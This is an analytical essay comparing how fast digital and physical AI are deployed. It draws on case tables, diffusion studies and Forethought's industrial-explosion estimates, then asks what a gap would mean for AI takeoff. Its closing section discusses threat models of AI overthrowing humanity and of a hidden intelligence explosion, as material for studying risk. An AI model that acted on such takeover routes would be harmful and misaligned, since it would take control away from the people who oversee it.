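| Work | Type | First convincing demonstration | Cost parity | Wide use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Digital | About 2025 | About 2025 | 2026, at Anthropic | Review of the code |
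| Translation | Digital | Disputed, 1954 to 2018 | From the start of free services | By 2016, for rough translation | Quality |
| Customer service | Digital | 2024 | By 2024 for simple chats | Not yet | Difficult requests and customers' preferences |
| Reading medical images | Digital | 2016–2018 | Unknown | Not yet without a doctor | Evidence, payment and liability |
| Choosing antibiotics | Digital | 1979, disputed | Unknown | Never, for MYCIN | Data entry and liability |
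| Vacuuming | Physical | 2001–2002 | Unclear, as most of the work is unpaid | About 2004 | Price, until 2002 |
| Attack by small drone | Physical | 2022 | Does not apply | About 2024 | Production |
| Carrying warehouse shelves | Physical | About 2006 | Probably by 2012 | About 2015, at Amazon | New equipment |
| Picking mixed goods | Physical | 2015–2016, below human speed | Unknown | Not yet | Variety of objects |
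| Driving taxis | Physical | Disputed, 2007 to 2020 | Unknown | Not yet, except in parts of a few cities | Rare but serious errors |
| Humanoid factory work | Physical | 2026, in single tasks | Not yet, except perhaps in single tasks | Not yet | Speed and adaptability |

Two of the five digital cases and three of the six physical ones reached wide use within about a decade of a plausible demonstration. In these cases, whether a system was digital or physical is a poor predictor of how fast it was deployed.

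The harm an uncaught mistake can do predicts the speed of deployment better than whether a system is digital or physical. Rough translation, tested code, vacuuming and shelf-carrying all spread quickly, and their mistakes are usually minor or easy to catch. Reading scans without a doctor, choosing antibiotics and driving taxis took much longer, and a mistake in any of them can kill someone. Computer-aided mammography also fits this pattern, because a radiologist could ignore the software's marks.

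But humanoids are still rare in factories, even though a dropped bracket does little harm. The same goes for picking goods. In both cases the main problem is that robots have not matched people at the whole job, so the lag between capability and deployment has barely started. Physical work does seem different here, because language models had a vast supply of text to learn from, while robot developers have to record much of their data one movement at a time. This delays the development of capable robots, which is separate from slow deployment once they exist.

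Regulation and the seriousness of errors overlap so much that it is hard to separate their effects in these cases. Arizona's early openness to self-driving cars suggests that removing rules is not enough to make a dangerous machine ready. IDx-DR started slowly even after it was approved because clinics also needed a way to get paid, which suggests that a safe system needs more than approval to come into use.

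The need for new equipment affects how quickly a technology expands more than how quickly it starts. Drones and robot vacuums started quickly despite needing factories, while scan-reading software was slow to start even though it needed almost no new equipment. Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of the company's chats in its first month, whereas Waymo took almost six years after opening to the public to reach 3,800 cars. The number of cheap machines made from existing parts can grow much faster than the number of cars, as it did with Ukraine's drones.

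Falling machine prices were clearly decisive only for robot vacuums, though they may also have been decisive for drones. In customer service and translation, AI became cheap long before it was good enough to do all of the work.

### The longer historical record

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined how 15 technologies spread across 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but about 15 years for mobile phones.

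Newer technologies spread faster, which could make digital technology seem to spread faster than it does. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet are among the newest in the study, while most of the older ones are physical, such as railways, cars and electric power. A short lag for the internet could reflect better trade and communications in recent decades as much as the nature of digital goods. The three digital technologies also required physical equipment to be built.

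Comin and Hobijn's lag also differs from a deployment lag because it starts with the invention, which may be decades before the technology works well, and ends when a country begins to use it, which may be decades before most people there do. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling behind in how intensively they used them.

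Generative AI spread faster than personal computers did. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after the first mass-market model. Part of generative AI's speed is due to several decades of earlier investment in hardware. Most people who tried ChatGPT already had a phone or computer, while early computer users had to buy an expensive machine.

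### Trying a tool and doing the work with it

In the same survey, nearly 40% of people had used generative AI, but it helped with only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Treating the first figure as a measure of automated work in 2024 would have overstated it by a factor of more than ten. Both figures are now more than two years old, and the share of hours has probably risen a lot.

Even working hours spent using AI overstate automation, because the person using it is still working. Employment figures come closer to measuring replaced labour, but many other things affect them. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. Two months later, a Stanford study of payroll data found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown more slowly in jobs exposed to AI than in others, mostly because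 of weaker hiring. The study does not present this as proof that AI was the cause.

Productivity can mislead in the opposite direction. Research cited by Hannover Messe, based on American census data, suggests that adopting AI at first lowers a manufacturer's productivity by about 1.3 percentage points. If firms need to reorganise before they benefit, an early fall in productivity does not prove that a technology has failed, whether it is office software or a robot.

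### Why the test is weak

Eleven cases are too few for a statistical comparison. They were deliberately chosen to include fast and slow examples of each type, so the share of each type that spread quickly depends partly on how the cases were picked. Famous cases such as the Roomba are also unrepresentative, because few people remember household robots that nobody bought or office programs that companies tried for a month and dropped.

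Another problem is that errors are easy to call minor after people have accepted them. In 2002 someone might have predicted that owners would not tolerate a vacuum cleaner that missed spots, and in 2023 many programmers thought mistakes in AI-written code would be serious.

Unfinished cases can also bias the comparison. The final lag for robotaxis and humanoid robots isn't known yet, only a minimum that grows every year. Leaving them out would make physical AI look faster to deploy than it is, and counting them as failures would make it look slower.

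The choice between disputed starting dates can reverse the ranking. Counting from the 1954 demonstration, translation software took 62 years to reach wide use, three times as long as robotaxis have had since the 2005 desert contest. Counting from when each system matched human performance, translation software had no lag, while robotaxis have already gone about six years without reaching wide use. A fairer test would list tasks as soon as machines first do them to a human standard and then track all of them, including those that never become famous.

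## What would a gap between the two lags mean for takeoff?

If digital AI comes into routine use years before robots can do most physical work, takeoff will happen in stages. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a plausible order. AI automates cognitive work first, including research on AI itself. It then directs human manual workers, who produce much more than before. Later, robots do the manual work too, and robots and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar call this rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production an industrial explosion. They also describe a far more speculative final stage, in which tiny machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

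### AI directing human workers

An AI could advise a bricklayer through an ordinary phone. The camera and microphone would let it notice mistakes as they happened, and recordings from thousands of workers would help it plan the whole site better. This would require no new machines, so it could begin soon after AI became good enough at planning.

Forethought guesses that such direction could raise physical output about 10-fold:

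| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2-fold |
| Better-run organisations | about 3-fold |
| More manual workers, as people leave cognitive jobs | about 2-fold |

These multiply to 12, which the note rounds to 10. Studies of individual firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

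The total is probably too high. Top firms may be productive partly because they hire the best workers, so multiplying the two gains may count the same advantage twice. They may also own better machines, which advice can't replace. A bakery that makes ten times as much bread needs ten times as much flour and probably more ovens. The number of manual workers can double only where about half of all workers now do cognitive jobs, which is not true of most poor countries.

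### Why robots would multiply more slowly than AI improves

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the rapid progress in AI, because developers have far more data on cognitive work, which also avoids the complications of the physical world. It also expects the industrial explosion to be slower once it starts, partly because robot technology improves more slowly. AI algorithms at least double in efficiency each year, and cheaper chips raise the combined gain to at least 2.8-fold a year. Forethought guesses that robots improve 1.2- to 2-fold a year.

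The feedback loop is also longer for robots. A company that trains a better AI can run millions of copies at once and put them to work on the next model. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturers would need years to make millions of them, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

A longer loop doesn't always mean slower growth, since a loop that takes a year and quadruples output is as fast as one that takes six months and doubles it. The case for self-reinforcing growth may also be stronger for industry than for software, as Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues. One reason to think so is that doubling the number of robots and factories can roughly double output without any new ideas, while better software requires discoveries that may get harder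 to make.

### How fast could robots double?

The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years. Forethought estimates how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but the robots were otherwise like today's.

One estimate compares the value of physical capital, such as buildings and machines, with the value of what it produces each year. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value (the note gives both figures in billions, apparently by mistake). If all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. If the new capital were also put to use immediately, doubling would take only about 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.48). Forethought thinks excellent management by AI could shorten the two years by a factor of two to four, so it estimates a year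 or less.

The main weakness of the estimate is that much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, can't be used to produce other goods, and a bakery can't easily switch to making machine tools. The capital figure also leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that factories depend on, and some output has to replace worn-out machines. The gain from better management is a guess, and without it the estimate would be about two years.

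The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid would earn back the cost of making it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and Forethought doubles that by assuming the robot would match the most productive workers. It would therefore do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back its $100,000 construction cost in five months.

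That is too fast, because today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself within a year, so its cost per robot would be ten times as high. If s is the share of the present price that pays for factories, the doubling time T in years has to satisfy

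240 × T = 100 × (1 − s + 10s/T)

where the amounts are in thousands of dollars. When s is 20%, T is 1.1 years, and even when s is 100%, T is only 2 years. This fits Forethought's adjusted range of one to two years, which it then reduces to about a year or less because free cognitive labour would make robots cheaper to build.

Forethought gives this method less weight, and the productivity assumption is a good reason to. At 40% of an average worker's speed, a robot working around the clock would do $48,000 worth of work a year and take 25 months to pay for itself, even before the correction for factories. The wage also reflects a scarcity of workers. As robots became more common, the price of an hour of manual work would fall, and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself.

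Forethought gives about a year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix, where it notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was high. One to three years seems reasonable given this evidence.

Binder reaches a similar figure with more detailed data. American input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment each industry holds. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate the fastest rate at which these industries could grow together if robots replaced the workers and the economy reinvested its output. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

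These tables include the mines and power stations that the manufacturing figures leave out. But the two results are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its capital method. Binder also found that a 10-fold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, because robots and chips make up a small part of total output. The price of a robot can therefore have very little effect on how fast a fully automated economy grows, even if it matters a lot to the first laundries that buy one.

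Growth in the first few years would be slower than these doubling times suggest, because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years.

### Does AI research need robots?

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress from AI improving AI software, without more hardware. A lack of robots would not have to delay it, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI could do this research even if it could not walk around the office or make coffee.

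Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies would be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The falling price of AI contributes to this, because when better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, the same chips can run more automated researchers.

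Whether the process keeps going depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Suppose r is 0.7 and a company doubles its effort once. Efficiency rises by 0.7 doublings, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who add another 0.49 doublings, then 0.34, and so on. The total is r ÷ (1 − r), or 2.3 doublings. This makes the software about 5 times as efficient, and progress then returns to its earlier pace. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, until the software approaches the limits of the hardware.

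*the ai explosion might never happen* explains that Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy allows for both outcomes. The model's median estimate for takeoff, measured from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. At the upper end, a robot industry that doubled every year or two could grow many times over before takeoff ended.

In September, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises his reasons, which include that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

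That last reason has weakened since. In November the evaluation organisation METR reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025. It found that AI itself probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Smith points out that the report relies on data outsiders can't see. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found an acceleration, but they found that each unit of progress was costing more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

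An acceleration caused by AI need not be self-sustaining, a distinction central to *economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). Progress would speed up for a while even in the example where r is 0.7. The METR report is good evidence that the feedback loop exists but much weaker evidence that it will be self-sustaining.

Forecasters still disagree about how likely a software-only explosion is. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives one a 10 to 20% chance within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier episode of Patel's podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades.

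### How chips and experiments tie AI research to the physical world

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. If their number grew 1,000-fold but the hardware stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Small experiments may miss the most important ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses breakthroughs that pay off only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

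*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, adds that the more agents and computing a company devotes to a problem, the more of the effort goes to waste and repetition. A simple model in *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* makes the dependence on hardware explicit. Capability I and computing C together produce new capability:

dI/dt ∝ I^α × C^(1−α)

If α is 0.5 and computing stays fixed, capability grows with the square of time, so its percentage growth keeps slowing. But the model's conclusion is nearly built into its assumptions, because software alone can't cause an explosion when α is below 1.

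If researchers do need more hardware, progress will depend on factories again. A chip takes three months to make, as geohot (2026) points out in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, and a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks at sea no matter how capable the customer's AI is. Chips could also get more expensive to rent. Clark reports Patel's argument that companies will bid more for each chip because smarter models will let them earn more from it. The price of a fixed task could still fall if newer models needed much less computing to do it.

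Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip design and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and the chip production loop the longest, because making more chips requires new factories. If software progress stalled, the two hardware loops could still drive an explosion, though Forethought expects it would start more gradually. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the evidence for the chip loop is stronger than for the software one. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many AI workers, whose earnings can pay for more chips.

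AI research therefore doesn't need robots to get started. It may eventually need more chips and power stations than people can build quickly, and robots would then matter a great deal.

### When physical work limits output

Suppose a company builds one house at a time, and each house takes 10 weeks to design and 10 weeks to build. If AI makes design instant and free, the company finishes a house every 10 weeks instead of every 20. Its output doubles, but further improvements in design can't raise it any higher.

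If C is the speed of cognitive work and P the speed of physical work, both relative to today, the company's output is

1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

With P fixed at 1:

| Speed of cognitive work | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

Economists call inputs like these complements, because a lot more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. How easily it can is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the example. When cognitive work starts with half of the weight, unlimited cognitive work raises output by at most

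2^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity and is less than 1. The limit is 1.2-fold if σ is 0.2 and 16-fold if it is 0.8. At 1 or above, there is no limit. Nobody knows the right value for an economy full of advanced AI, so the argument gives a good reason to expect a limit but says little about how high it is.

The limit also rises when physical work speeds up. P would increase if AI gave the builders better instructions, or if designers who had lost their jobs joined them. Binder uses this second effect to argue that a few jobs that machines can't do would not prevent an industrial explosion. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, provided everyone who lost other work could do the remaining tasks. That condition is plausible for carrying and cleaning, but much less so for tasks that take years of training.

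### Can general language models control robots?

If digital AI also makes robots better and cheaper, the gap between the two deployment lags could close faster than past robot prices suggest. It could do this most directly through control software. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

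GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra made no mistakes in playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But the tasks that households would pay for were among the hardest. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

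Tests on real robots also show rapid progress. The robotics company XDOF had language models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model was the first to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts in earlier tests.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) says that relative robot capabilities rose more than 9-fold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. The index measures a system's odds of beating an older robot model, so progress looks larger than it might feel to a user. For example, a system that goes from winning 50% of its comparisons to winning 90% has raised its odds 9-fold. On five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80%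 of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. This weakens the case that robots must wait for developers to record vast numbers of movements, since some of what a model learns from text, code and images apparently carries over to controlling robots. However, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly and did much better when they supervised a controller that was already trained.

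The robots are also slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post from MIT, notes that language-model agents pause between commands for the model's reasoning and for data to cross the internet. Playground projects that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark in minutes, for about $12 each. That is the cost of 24 minutes of work by a person paid $30 an hour.

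### Other ways AI could make robots cheaper

Better software can replace expensive parts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after the company trained them on more demonstrations. Omitting a costly force sensor lowers a robot's price immediately, without manufacturers having to build more robots first.

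AI could also help design the parts. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra can already make a detailed 3D model of a car's transmission. But a gearbox that stays accurate after years of heavy use is much harder to make than a 3D model, and someone still has to build and test the gearbox. Simulation could let engineers reject many bad designs and train control software before building anything. It would help most with rigid parts and least with cloth and other soft objects, which are hard to simulate.

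In factories, AI could schedule work, find the causes of defects and order parts before they run out. Geohot, whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, doubts that intelligence would remove the main delays. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven. An AI could probably diagnose these problems sooner, but the factory would still have to wait for replacement parts.

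Robots that build robots may save less money than one might expect. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 workers. That is about 24 hours of work per robot, or $720 at $30 an hour. Robots could save more by also replacing workers at suppliers and mines. Their main advantage would be letting production keep growing after factories ran out of people to hire.

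### Would superintelligence steepen the experience curve?

One reader of Forethought's note expected superintelligence to learn faster than people and need fewer experiments, so that each doubling of robot production would cut costs by more. A co-author replied that if superintelligence learned 10 times as much from every robot, manufacturers would get a one-time gain, as if they had suddenly made 10 times as many. After that, costs would fall by the same percentage per doubling as before.

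The reader countered that engineers who understand physics can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while people working by trial and error might fail a thousand times first. The author thought a permanently steeper curve would be odd because superintelligence's advantage per robot would have to keep growing, from 10-fold to perhaps more than 1,000-fold. They came closer to agreement on a third possibility, in which human engineers eventually can't reduce costs any further but superintelligence can.

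A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Forethought assumes that when robots become half as expensive to make, their number grows twice as fast. In the baseline, the first doubling takes a year and costs halve with every three doublings, a learning rate of 21%. In the second row below, experience gets a one-time 10-fold boost after the first year, making growth 2.15 times (10^(1/3)) as fast from then on. In the third, costs halve with every 1.5 doublings, a learning rate of 37%.

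| Assumption | Time to 8 times as many robots | Time to 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| No change in learning | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| One-time 10-fold gain | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Steeper curve | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

For the first thousandfold increase, it hardly matters which view is right. The one-time gain even saves more time early on. The steeper curve saves more time only later, when the tenth doubling would take about 6 days instead of 3 weeks.

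Neither speed is realistic while a factory takes at least six months to build. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that growth can't accelerate towards infinity unless the time for one round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. A solar-powered economy would face another delay, because a solar panel currently takes about a year to generate the energy needed to make another. How quickly engineers could shorten these delays probably matters more to the timing than the slope of the curve.

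### Who would lose work first, and for how long would people be needed?

If the stages come in this order, office workers would face competition from AI well before most manual workers did. Demand for builders, electricians and machinists could rise at the same time. Binder expects investors to bid for construction workers and machinery in the early years, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might bring more people into factories. Manual wages might not rise with demand, since former office workers would be looking for the same jobs.

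People could remain necessary for physical work for a long time even after robots could do all of it. Suppose 10 million such robots exist, each does the work of three people by running around the clock, and a billion people do physical work. The number of robots would have to double about five times to replace all of those people. That would take five years if the number doubles every year, 10 if it doubles every two years, and 30 if it doubles every six years, which is the most recent pace.

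Robots may become capable long before they become common. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An employer could therefore see a convincing demonstration years before anyone could supply enough robots to replace its staff.

### Does the gap give people time to respond?

A slow physical stage could make AI easier to control. Many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve new physical infrastructure, according to Forethought, so a slower industrial explosion would delay them. New factories are also hard to hide, and governments could set rules during the years it takes to build them.

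But digital AI could do a lot of harm before robots were common. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons and a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers. Neither necessarily requires a large robot industry, and an AI that could direct millions of human workers would already be able to do a lot in the physical world.

Some researchers think there is very little time. In a September 2026 paper on automated AI research, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act (described in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). In November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). On that schedule, the current scarcity of robots offers little protection.

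The gap could also lead people to underestimate AI. In the house-building example, output would less than double even if cognitive work became 100 times faster, so someone who judged AI by economic growth would miss most of the change. The number of robots in use would be just as misleading, because it could still be small after AI had surpassed human experts at work done on computers.

Countries might also draw the wrong conclusions. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could fall behind in building advanced AI but still be the first to achieve industrial dominance. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much, including weapons. The country with the best models might therefore soon lose its lead if another country built robots and power stations faster.

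A software intelligence explosion would be especially easy to miss, because it could happen inside existing data centres. AI companies own the data that would best show whether one had begun, such as how much AI speeds up their research. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the case for making such data public. Without access to it, outsiders might learn how far AI had advanced only when a company released a model or the new technology reached the physical economy.
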